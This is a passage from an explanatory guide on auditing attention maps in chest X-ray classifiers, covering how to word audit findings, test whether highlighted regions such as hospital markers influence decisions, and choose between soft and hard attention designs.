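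> On 400 X-rays from hospitals A and B, replacing the lung region with the most attention changed 31.0% of decisions (± 4.5 points). Replacing random regions of the same size changed 2.5%, and replacing the hospital marker changed 2.0%. These results support using the map as evidence that the lungs influenced the classifier's decisions and that the marker had little influence. They do not rule out other influences.

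*If the results contradict the map.* For the soft-attention classifier in the example, the report could read:

> The map gave the hospital marker 4% of its weight, but replacing the marker changed 41.0% of 400 decisions (± 4.8 points). Control edits that preserved the hospital's identity or altered random regions changed no more than 2.5% of decisions. These results contradict the claim that the classifier does not rely on the marker, so the map should not serve as evidence for it.

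*If the auditor did not test the map.* An auditor may receive printed maps but no way to submit edited images:

> The supplier provided attention maps for 400 X-rays. The auditors could not run the classifier on altered images and did not test whether the highlighted regions influenced its decisions. The maps are not evidence that the classifier relied on the lungs or ignored the hospital marker.

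"We found no evidence that the classifier relies on the marker" would be a poor substitute for the last statement, because a reader could easily assume that someone had looked for such evidence. Inconclusive results also need their own wording, including the numbers and the limits they failed to meet.

An audit's results also apply only to the kinds of images the auditor tested. Chapagai and colleagues found that a classifier's heat maps became less concentrated on the chest for some findings at new hospitals, so auditors shouldn't assume that results from one hospital hold at another.

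### Choosing a design for a system that will face an audit

Soft attention is a reasonable choice if the developer needs an accurate model that is easy to train and the auditor will be able to edit the model's inputs. The attention map can suggest which regions to test first. Soft attention is a poor choice if the developer must guarantee that certain pixels had no influence, because even a weight of 4% lets information through.

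Hard attention on the raw image can provide such a guarantee for the predictor if the predictor receives only the selected parts. It makes most sense when a small part of the image is enough for the task and the developer can accept some loss of accuracy. The selector should preferably read only the parts it has already passed to the predictor, since otherwise the auditor has to test its choices as well.

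The deployed system also has to be the one the guarantee covers. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) masks parts of an image with noise before classification. Its masks are faithful by design to the prediction from the masked image, but not necessarily to the prediction from the full image. The paper therefore tested faithfulness to the full-image prediction on 500 photographs by removing and adding pixels. Its masks outperformed a standard occlusion method only after about 20% of the pixels had been removed or added. A developer who wants the guarantee should deploy the masked version and use its decisions.

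Sometimes it is best not to use an attention map. For warning doctors about likely errors, the evidence from Chapagai and colleagues favours using the model's confidence instead. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one classifier's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half whose heat maps were most concentrated on the chest reduced it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting by heat map slightly increased the share of false findings, from 63.6% to 64.8%. These heat maps came from gradients, not attention weights, so they are only indirect evidence about attention maps.

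A map is also unnecessary if the developer already knows which region should have no influence. Removing the hospital marker from every X-ray, in both training and deployment, is simpler than training a model not to use it and then trying to prove that it doesn't. The auditor would still need to test for other shortcuts, because DeGrave and colleagues also found signs that their models used image borders and the position of patients' shoulders.
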